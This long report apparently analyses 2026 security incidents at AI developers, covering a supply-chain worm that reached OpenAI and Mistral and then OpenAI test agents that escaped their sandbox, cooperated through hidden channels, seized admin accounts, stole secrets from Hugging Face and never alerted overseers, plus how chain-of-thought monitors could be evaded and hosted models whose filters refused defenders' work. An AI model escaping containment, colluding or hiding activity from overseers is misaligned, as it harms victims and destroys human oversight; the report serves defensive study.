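Outsiders noticed the attack within about half an hour. TanStack had no alarm of its own and admits it was partly lucky. The malicious code broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to notice, and the attackers had copied a known script word for word. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Nearly all of the affected packages had other software depending on them, so npm's rules barred the maintainers from deleting them, and they had to wait for npm's staff.

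By then the worm had spread to other projects. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counted 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages. NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026) gave 373 versions of at least 169 packages and warned that counts varied between trackers.

### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, reports that the worm infected two employees' devices in the company's corporate environment. The worm then accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and sent out a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI says nothing else in the repositories was affected.

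OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended user sessions and replaced all the credentials in those repositories. It also temporarily restricted code deployment and hired an outside forensics firm.

The repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI did not report that anyone had taken them, but it described its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted" and replaced them as a precaution. An attacker with a stolen key could have passed off malware as ChatGPT, much as Stuxnet's drivers passed as Realtek's.

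Mac users had until 12 June to update four OpenAI products, including the ChatGPT app. On that date OpenAI would revoke the old certificate, and macOS would block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with it. OpenAI delayed the revocation because revoking the certificate immediately could have locked out legitimate users. In the meantime, it had Apple's notarisation service, which checks Mac software before release, stop accepting new apps signed with the old certificate. A Mac would then block a fake app by default, though its owner could override the block.

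OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also found no malware with OpenAI's signature, no misuse of the stolen credentials and no further access by the attackers.

OpenAI was still installing a setting that would have prevented the infection, a minimum release age, which refuses any package published too recently. The two infected devices did not have it yet. OpenAI was also adding software to check the provenance of new packages, but checking only that the provenance record was valid would have let the TanStack packages through.

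OpenAI had sped up this work after an earlier attack. On 31 March a workflow that it used to sign Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another widely used package. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the Axios compromise to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group, and reports that OpenAI replaced its Mac certificates in April as well. The second attack came about six weeks after the first, before OpenAI had finished rolling out its new controls.

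### Mistral and other AI firms

At Mistral the worm also spread to customers. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one developer's device. The worm published, on npm and PyPI, poisoned versions of the packages that customers use to connect their software to Mistral's models. The npm versions did nothing because they referred to a file that did not exist. The PyPI version collected credentials from Linux machines whenever a program loaded it.

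The first of these packages appeared at 22:45 UTC, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026). That was almost three hours after a researcher publicly described the TanStack attack. The worm may have infected the developer's device before the warning, but the warning came too late, or reached too few people, to stop the poisoned packages from being published. They stayed online for two to four hours.

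Mistral found no impact on its infrastructure and closed its investigation on 14 May. TeamPCP, however, offered to sell what it described as about 5 gigabytes of Mistral's internal source code for $25,000. Both claims could be true, since a developer's laptop can hold a lot of code without giving access to the company's servers, but criminals also exaggerate what they have for sale.

Attackers poisoned a package from Guardrails AI, whose software checks the output of language models, in the same wave. In March, TeamPCP had attacked LiteLLM, a gateway that connects users to more than 100 language models. The security company CloudSEK found that the attackers had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations through LiteLLM (cited in KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) traces that breach, and the one at the training-data supplier Mercor, to an earlier compromise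 of Trivy, a program that companies use to look for security flaws.

None of these reports describes the theft of model weights. The attackers mostly collected credentials, which can give access to many kinds of company. AI firms were among the victims largely because they use the same packages as everyone else.

### The charges in Australia

On 26 August 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the younger man faces eight charges, including unauthorised modification of data, dealing with proceeds of crime worth at least $100,000, and refusing to hand over device passwords. The older man faces six related charges. The maximum sentences add up to 82 years, though courts often let sentences run at the same time. According to ThePrint, US prosecutors separately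 announced an indictment of the younger man for conspiracy to commit computer fraud and for obtaining information from a protected computer. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Police estimate that the campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed over 500,000 credentials and cost victims hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. The number of victims is likely to rise. A police commander says in ramimac.me's transcript of the press conference, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), that officers had seized 100 terabytes of data from one address and had not finished reviewing it.

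TeamPCP's self-described spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity in July that they had personally earned about $20,000 in total from working with the group. That figure may be too low, and it excludes other members' earnings. The spokesperson also claimed to have stopped committing crimes for the group in March, before the attack on LiteLLM.

The arrests could not stop the worm, because TeamPCP had released its code for free in May and offered $1,000 to whoever mounted the largest attack with it. In early August, a variant called ChainDrop spread through npm. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher number on the same day. The two billion monthly installs measure the packages' popularity and are a poor guide to how many machines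 the worm infected.

In September, after the arrests, an older Shai-Hulud payload turned up in four npm releases (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). On 8 October another variant poisoned the npm package tensorlake and looked for credentials, including Claude settings. This variant also produced valid provenance records, and it deletes a victim's files if someone revokes the stolen tokens (Cross, 2026, *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*). Because anyone can now adapt the code, a resemblance to Shai-Hulud is now weak evidence of who is behind an attack.

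### What a criminal worm shows about a state's

Mini Shai-Hulud was not state-grade. Building it required only published methods, and outsiders noticed it within the hour. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido who has followed TeamPCP closely, told KrebsOnSecurity that groups like TeamPCP are noisy, make mistakes and take risks no intelligence service would accept.

Even so, the worm got past several barriers at OpenAI. It came in through a supplier's software, ran on employees' devices and used their access to enter private repositories, some of which held signing certificates. At Mistral it also gained the ability to publish software in the company's name. An intelligence service could presumably do the same, and the Axios case is more direct evidence of this. In that case, malware from a North Korean group reached the process that signs a frontier developer's apps,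 although it came in a poisoned update rather than a worm.

A worm can go further inside a company than it did at OpenAI. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) describes a case from the security company Mandiant. An attacker hijacked an AI coding assistant session at an unnamed software provider, and the assistant recommended a package the attacker had poisoned. The attacker stole GitHub tokens, then spread Shai-Hulud through about 100 internal repositories and took source code for the company's products. One of the company's own packages then infected a second employee's machine. AI developers use coding assistants heavily, so the same could easily happen to them.

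These cases give almost no evidence about how well the barriers around model weights work. There is no sign that the worm tried to get past the multi-person approvals, the egress limits or the network controls on the research clusters. It took no weights, but it was looking for credentials, so this does not show that those defences work. The cases also do not show whether a company would notice an intruder who stayed quiet for months.

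A minimum release age, which would have protected OpenAI's two devices, might also fail against a state, because it works only if somebody discovers the malware during the waiting period. In July, GitHub introduced a three-day wait for its tool that fetches package updates automatically. That is ample for malware that outsiders find in half an hour, but a state could write a package that behaved normally for a month before doing anything suspicious. The wait is still worth having because it is easy to adopt and stops the attacks that companies face most often.

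### Whether "no evidence of access" means no access

A company's failure to find evidence of a wider breach is more informative if its investigation was likely to detect one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an intruder moved from the infected laptops to more sensitive systems. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 percent if the investigation had a 90 percent chance of detecting such a move, but only to about 7 percent if it had a 30 percent chance.

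OpenAI's investigators were probably closer to the first case. They had outside help, and they knew what to look for because researchers had already published what the worm did and what traces it left. But OpenAI published its findings only two days after the attack, and a skilled intruder using the same opening might have left different traces or erased them.

OpenAI's findings vary in strength. The evidence on Mac apps is good because OpenAI reviewed every notarisation under the old certificates. An intruder on an employee's laptop would have found those records hard to change, since Apple runs the notarisation service outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI can be much less sure that nobody read a valuable research idea, because reading may leave only a log entry, and only if the system was recording access.

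Grafana Labs, a software company also hit by the TanStack attack, took longer. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company finished its internal investigation on 27 May, 16 days after the attack, and gave Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit. The investigation confirmed the company's initial finding that the intrusion had not gone beyond its GitHub environment. This is some evidence that early statements can prove correct, at least when the attackers are noisy criminals.

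A company that reports "no evidence" of further access could make the statement more informative by saying which systems it searched, how far back the logs went and whether the intruder could have altered them. Without those details, the statement is reasonable evidence that a worm like Mini Shai-Hulud got no further, but weak evidence that one like Duqu 2.0 didn't.

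## The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

Two months after the Mini Shai-Hulud infection at OpenAI, a much larger incident began at Hugging Face, whose website hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which were taking an internal test, and the intrusion was neither a worm nor a state operation. Hugging Face and OpenAI have published enough about it to make it the best-documented machine-speed intrusion into AI infrastructure.

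The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to learn what the models could do at their best. The models, working as agents, escaped their test environment and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, played a smaller part. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

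In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked how the intrusion differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. The main technical difference is that the Morris worm copied itself, while OpenAI's models kept running on OpenAI's machines and sent commands to a small program they had placed on Hugging Face's. The program spread to dozens of machines but depended on those commands, so the intrusion would have stalled if OpenAI had stopped the test. It was closer to an intrusion directed by human operators, with AI agents in their place.

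The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An old configuration mistake helped them a great deal by giving one shared credential administrator rights over several clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents also gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes in its review. It concluded that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets connected with the test.

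### The two timelines

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the internet against the rules | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network. On-call staff let the test continue | |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out a shared internal service | |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the service and take it offline | |
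| 7 July | Cybersecurity testing resumes | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents compromise production systems until the security team cuts their access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and staff begin stopping the test | |
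| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | The company confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found |

Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI. OpenAI's agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's machines early on 11 July, and their last recorded action came about 58 hours later. They had regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, but OpenAI staff did not begin stopping the test until almost 12 days later.

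The companies made the connection partly by accident. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because its attacker had used them.

Every important alert at OpenAI came on a weekend (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July). The agents also entered Hugging Face on a Saturday. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing for its delays, but attackers that operate every day will often arrive when few people are at work.

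### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort the signals from its security tools, because there are many more than people can read. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this triage exposed the compromise by linking signals from different parts of the system.

To work out what the intruding agents had done, the company then gave AI analysis agents a log of more than 17,000 events. One person spending a minute on each event would have needed about seven working weeks. The analysis agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

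The analysis was especially useful for finding stolen credentials. The agents had encrypted much of what they took, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding revealed. If Hugging Face had relied on that search to decide which credentials to replace, it could have left many stolen ones usable.

Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents made mistakes an intelligence service would try hard to avoid. While stopping the intrusion, the company recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the agents often left their encryption keys behind, repeated steps that had already worked and filled activity logs with incoherent text.

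Even with such good evidence, the company could not always tell what was dangerous. The agents had scattered pieces of test code across its systems that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), reported through SANS, a security training institute, that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to settle every doubtful case. The post-mortem lists mass replacement of credentials and AI-assisted reconstruction among the other measures that worked.

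### Late alerts and models that refused to help

The AI triage did not prevent a long weekend of damage. According to noze, several security tools had detected the intrusion, but nobody raised the alerts to the right level of urgency, and the signals were not connected in time. Hugging Face's praise for its triage is consistent with this account only if the system connected the signals late. Lee adds that each signal from the early probing was too weak for staff to normally act on.

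Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This keeps urgent alerts from going unseen, but it does not help with weak signals unless the company also gets better at combining them.

Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. Noze identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The intruders, meanwhile, were running with reduced safeguards.

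Hugging Face switched to Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders, but by then Hugging Face had done much of the analysis.

Hugging Face recommends that companies have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but it does not want hosted models to drop their safeguards. Lee argues that an arrangement for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar recommendation and advises trying the tools on real malicious material in advance.

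A frontier developer can presumably run its own models without these filters. But after an intrusion it may not be able to trust those models, or may have to shut down the clusters that run them, so it would still need a separate model on separate machines. If it suspected a particular government, it might also prefer not to depend on a model from that country, although running the model without an outside connection would remove much of the risk.

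### The warnings OpenAI missed

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents scanning other machines in the research network, and responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using a shared internal service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The decision is easier to understand because ExploitGym is a hacking test, and a model taking one might be expected to scan a network. That innocent explanation became much less convincing on 5 July, when the responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. But they treated the problem mainly as a compromised service, and testing resumed two days later. The agents were back on the internet within about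 a day.

The July response suffered partly because the people making the decision lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders responsible for the July response did not understand how important these observations were. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI to the unauthorised cooperation, and none did.

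Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after the first break-in "nothing short of negligence." That is harsh for the June decision but reasonable for the July one, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents could take over a shared service. It restarted the same kind of test without a reliable way to detect another takeover.

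On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that delay, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It also blocked ExploitGym throughout the company and cut most of the test machines' outside connections. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload that used the research model's family, but it found one more version on 29 July.

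Outsiders have checked some parts of this story better than others. The Internet Storm Center warned in July that OpenAI's disclosure could also serve as marketing for its models. Hugging Face's logs have since confirmed the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, or the response from 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it was working for OpenAI.

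### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most important reform reverses the choice its staff made in June. When its monitors raise a very serious alert, the system pages security and research staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. If a similar rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the activity about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

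The alerts come largely from chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI system reads the reasoning that another writes down before it acts. OpenAI already used this monitoring on many of its training runs but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. The company now requires it for training and evaluation of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model can use tools.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about breaking the rules. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar incident.

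OpenAI is also changing its infrastructure to put untrusted code behind two separate layers of network control, and a workload should no longer be able to change its own network limits. It is using its own models to test these barriers continually, because an engineer can weaken one by accident while changing something else. It is also adding decoys that raise an alert when an intruder touches them, and a tool that can stop every test of a given type across the company.

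OpenAI is writing down who may pause work, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. On 5 July, the responders knew how to repair the service, but nobody who had seen all the evidence decided whether the tests were safe to resume. Clearer authority should help, as long as warnings from research teams reach the people who hold it. Many of these changes were still in progress in late August, when the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

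Jessica Hebenstreit, another specialist quoted by IANS, complained that OpenAI had given other defenders little specific guidance. IANS suggests deciding in advance which agent behaviour counts as an incident and comparing activity across sessions. Both would have been useful at OpenAI, where each agent's actions looked less alarming than those of the whole group.

### What applies to a state worm

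A state's malware could exploit the same confusion as the agents did. A research cluster where models practise hacking already contains scanning, failed logins and attack code. If staff can dismiss these as part of a test, they could also dismiss a worm's activity, even if the company's tools detected it. Companies can address this by recording what each test is supposed to access and treating anything beyond that as an intrusion until somebody has explained it.

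The repair was incomplete. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier intrusion and used them to regain administrator access. They did not need any malware still running. A state worm's operators could leave keys behind deliberately, so closing the original entry point would not be enough.

With nobody directing them, the agents used several zero-days in software at the two companies. The intrusion was far too noisy to be state-grade, but it means that using several zero-days in an attack is weaker evidence that a government is responsible.

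Chain-of-thought monitoring would be much less useful against a state. OpenAI could read its models' reasoning because it ran them. A conventional worm has no reasoning to read, and a worm that carried a language model could encrypt or delete its reasoning. OpenAI could also stop the intruders by shutting down its own test, but that would not stop a worm running on captured machines.

An attack by a state may also do more damage than the intrusion at Hugging Face did. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and some limited their own actions. Axios describes one that refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", though it continued to use its stolen access. A state that wanted to destroy data would not hesitate in this way, and it would not phone its victim to ask for help with the stolen credentials.

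What happened inside OpenAI may be more informative for a frontier developer than what happened at Hugging Face, because it is direct evidence of how one such company dealt with intruders in its research systems. The agents started inside, so the incident did not test the outer perimeter, and OpenAI did not report that they reached any closed model weights. But agents first obtained forbidden internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them, and they caused an outage in the meantime. An intruder trying to avoid detection could probably have remained longer.

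## Detecting a worm built to stay hidden

OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged its escaped agents more than once in the summer of 2026, and staff misjudged the early alerts. A state-grade worm would probably cause fewer alerts, and most of them would have an ordinary explanation.

### Why matching known malware fails

Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known malware. Security teams also share "indicators of compromise", such as fingerprints of malicious files and the internet addresses that malware contacts. Both methods work only if an earlier victim found and described the malware. A new worm has no known earlier victim, and a state can give each target a different version.

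The intruders in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020 did much of this. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring networks. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, testified that the intruders had used different internet addresses to control each victim. Checking that the updates came from a trusted publisher would not have exposed the backdoor, because it was in a component with SolarWinds' own digital signature, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*.

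*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes malware that queries a language model while it runs in order to evade detection. Kutscher, of the security company Mandiant, recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead of relying only on indicators.

Matching is still worth doing because it takes few resources, stops a lot of criminal malware, and is the fastest way to find the other victims of a new worm once somebody has described it.

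### What defenders can watch instead

Someone using a stolen credential may log in from a new device, at a strange hour, or to a system that the real owner never uses. An alarm for unusual logins can catch the intruder however they got the credential. It misses malware that runs on the employee's own laptop and acts during working hours. It also causes many false alarms, because people travel, replace their phones and change teams. At an AI developer, agents also log in to systems all day with their users' permissions.

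A worm has to reach new machines, so traffic between machines that never normally communicate is an especially useful signal, and it can expose a worm whichever flaw the worm exploits. The signal is much weaker when the worm spreads through a system that normally connects to every machine, as Duqu 2.0 did when its operators pushed it out from a central server. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also warns that security software often cannot run on network appliances or on hypervisors, the programs that let one computer host several virtual machines. False alarms should be manageable in an office, where most laptops have no reason to contact one another, but could be constant in a training cluster, where each new job may connect a different set of machines.

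An alarm on reads of weight files can catch a thief before any data leaves. Few people and programs have access to the main weight storage, so an unfamiliar reader stands out there. Such reads are routine on research clusters, so an alarm there would have to depend on who is reading and how much. The alarm misses a worm that copies the weights from the memory of a machine that has already loaded them to serve users. It also doesn't help against the theft of research ideas.

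Defenders can look for bulk theft by monitoring how much data leaves the network, and limits on outbound data give them more time to notice it. But a thief can stay below the alarm threshold, and a worm built for sabotage may send nothing out. Backups, dataset transfers and a sudden rise in customers all cause false alarms. Where data is sent can be more informative than how much is sent. The SolarWinds backdoor first contacted its operators with tiny requests to look up an internet address, which no volume alarm would catch.

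Changes to build systems need their own alarm, because an intruder there can get malware into approved software. Schneier's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* quotes CrowdStrike's finding that a tool on the build server waited until Orion was compiling and then replaced one source file. Reviewing the source code would therefore not have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The tool's developers had also added safeguards so that builds would not fail and alert SolarWinds' programmers.

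One defence is to build the same code on two separate systems and compare the results. This catches tampering on one of them but misses malicious code that reviewers approved, or a poisoned package that both systems download. False alarms are rare once identical code always produces identical files. Getting to that point takes a lot of engineering, since even a timestamp can make two builds differ.

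Decoys are credentials, files or accounts that no legitimate user should touch. A company might leave a fake cloud key on every laptop and a fake model-weights file in a storage system. Any attempt to use the key or open the file raises an alarm. Decoys work well against malware that collects everything it finds, such as the Shai-Hulud variant that searched 469 places for credentials.

Decoy credentials should work better against a worm than against a careful person. Suppose one in ten of the credentials on each machine is a decoy. An operator who tries five at random has a 41 percent chance of using at least one decoy, while a worm that tries 50 has a better than 99 percent chance. An intruder who already knows which credential to use, or an insider who knows where the decoys are, can avoid them. False alarms are rare but possible, because backup programs, security scanners and AI agents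 may open every file in a folder. Most of the effort goes into keeping the decoys believable and secret.

### How FireEye found the SolarWinds attack

The SolarWinds campaign is one of the best-documented cases of a company finding a top state intruder through one small anomaly. It is evidence about worms only by analogy, because the attackers got in through a poisoned update and then directed the intrusions themselves.

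GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an audit for the US Congress, dates the first breach of SolarWinds' network to January 2019 or earlier. In October 2019, the intruders tested their method by adding harmless code to SolarWinds' Orion software. They began inserting the SUNBURST backdoor in February 2020. SolarWinds unknowingly distributed it in updates from late March to early June.

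SUNBURST stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation, so anyone who watched a new update for a few days would have seen nothing wrong. It then sent information about the victim to its operators, who decided whether to go further. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the backdoor but that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. A National Security Council official counted nine US federal agencies among the victims.

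Palo Alto Networks, another security company, came close to exposing the campaign. Its research group, Unit 42, reports that the company's Orion server contacted the intruders' domain on 29 September and downloaded a second piece of malware on 5 October. Security software blocked the malware after recognising its behaviour. Staff isolated the server, checked the rest of the network and told SolarWinds, but they thought it was a single incident.

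The US Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcy cases, had also reported suspicious activity involving Orion. According to Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024), SolarWinds could not find the root cause of either incident. Palo Alto's defences had worked, but neither it nor SolarWinds had found out how the attacker got onto the server.

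FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant, got its first clue in late November. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (Mandia, 2021), by its chief executive at the time, describes an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered the device, which meant somebody else had access to the network.

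FireEye put more than 100 employees on the investigation, when it could have removed the phone, changed the password and closed the case. On 8 December it announced that an attacker, probably a state, had accessed the tools it used to test customers' defences, but it still did not know how the attacker had got in.

The earliest evidence of the intrusion was on a SolarWinds server. Investigators had run out of other leads, so they took the Orion software apart. Mandia told the Senate that the Orion update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and that the team faced more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor runs. The investigators found the backdoor, told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect it the next day.

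Old detection methods then became useful again. SecurityWeek's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* reports that the security firm Volexity used FireEye's indicators to link the same group to an attack on a US think tank earlier that year. Unit 42 searched its records for requests to the intruders' domain and found some dating back to April.

Any company could easily copy FireEye's first step, which was to ask whether the employee had registered the phone. The investigation that followed is much harder to copy, because FireEye investigated break-ins for a living, and Mandia said almost all of the investigators had about 10,000 hours of experience. An AI developer would probably need outside help to do the same.

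A worm might never register a phone, since human intruders do that to keep their access. But a worm that spread with stolen credentials would still have to log in to new machines, and each login would give someone another chance to ask the account's owner about it.

### One true alert among a hundred false ones

Every large company gets many alerts like FireEye's phone alert, and they usually have innocent causes. Suppose a company's systems record ten million events a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 100,000, producing 100 false alerts. If an intruder causes one true alert that day, an analyst who picks an alert at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. At 15 minutes each, checking every alert would take about 25 hours.

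A team with 100 false alerts a day cannot treat every one as an emergency, which makes it hard to follow Mandiant's advice to treat even routine malware alerts as high priority. Mandiant recommends this because criminals who get into a network now often pass their access to a more dangerous group almost at once. The median time to this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

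Combining signals helps a great deal. Suppose the company has 10,000 machines and three detectors, such as ones for logins, internal traffic and decoys. Each detector falsely flags 100 machines a day, or 1 percent of them, and has a 70 percent chance of flagging a machine that an intruder is using that day. Suppose also that the detectors' errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alert about a machine | False alerts | Chance of catching the intruder that day |
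|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 100 a day | 70% |
| Two particular detectors both flag it | 1 a day | 49% |
| At least two of the three flag it | 3 a day | 78% |
| All three flag it | 1 every 100 days | 34% |

Requiring every detector to agree removes nearly all the false alerts but misses most intrusions. A rule that requires any two of three detectors to agree gives fewer false alerts than a single detector and also misses fewer intrusions.

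Real signals are not fully independent. An engineer who joins a new project may log in to unfamiliar systems and cause new internal traffic on the same day. If 20 engineers a day did this, the two-of-three rule would produce about 23 false alerts a day instead of three. Intruders can also avoid several detectors at once, for example by working only through an employee's normal machine and account.

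Working slowly also helps an intruder stay hidden. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quotes Mandia describing intruders who were active for three hours one day and then not again for a week. Such intruders might never set off two detectors on the same day. The company could look for matches over 30 days, but in that time about 1,700 of the 10,000 machines would set off at least two detectors by chance.

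Most days also have no intruder. If an intruder were active on one day in 1,000, the two-of-three rule would produce about 3,000 false alerts over those 1,000 days and at most one true alert. A match between two signals therefore justifies examining a machine quickly, but not shutting down a company.

### How long intruders stay

Mandiant's 2026 report gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, which is the better guide for an AI developer worried about states. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor that attackers often put on network appliances, lasted 393 days on average.

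These figures probably understate the problem, because they include only detected intrusions. The overall median also includes ransomware, whose operators often reveal themselves to demand payment. In 14 percent of all cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker.

The espionage figure can be used in Brown and colleagues' formula for weight theft. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 122 days would put it at about 0.6 percent. At that rate, a thief limited to 1 megabit a second would have a 59 percent chance of copying a one-terabyte model unnoticed, which would take 93 days. Compressing the model sevenfold first would raise the chance to 93 percent. Sending out weights may be easier to notice than ordinary spying, so the thief's real odds could be worse, but an egress limit needs to be paired with better detection than the typical espionage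 victim had.

### Keeping logs out of the intruder's reach

An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can delete or change its logs. Mandiant has seen sophisticated attackers clear logs and disguise changes to files, leaving investigators almost unable to reconstruct what the attackers stole. It recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and raising an alert when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. Machines also stop sending logs when they crash or lose their connection, so on a large cluster this alert will often be a false alarm.

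The central store needs protection from the same intruder. If its administrators log in through the company's main identity system, a worm that controls that system may be able to delete everything. Separate accounts help, as does storage that accepts new entries but lets no one change or delete old ones for a fixed period.

Even a perfect log store preserves only the entries it receives, and malware can make a machine send false ones. The company can check those entries against records from other equipment. If a server's logs show little activity overnight but the network equipment recorded a large transfer from it, at least one of the records is wrong.

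Keeping logs for longer is expensive but important. Many companies delete them after 90 days. In an average BRICKSTORM case, that would leave investigators with no record of the first 303 days, including how the intruder got in. After SolarWinds, GAO found that some US agencies had kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others had kept none. Eight of the 12 agencies that shared their lessons from SolarWinds and a second large hacking campaign said gaps in their records had prevented a quick response.

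### Letting AI sort the alerts

AI triage could make the 100 daily alerts manageable. Suppose a model dismisses 99 percent of the false alerts but also one true alert in ten. Analysts would then have about one false alert a day to check and would still see 90 percent of the true ones, which is more than most changes to a detector would achieve.

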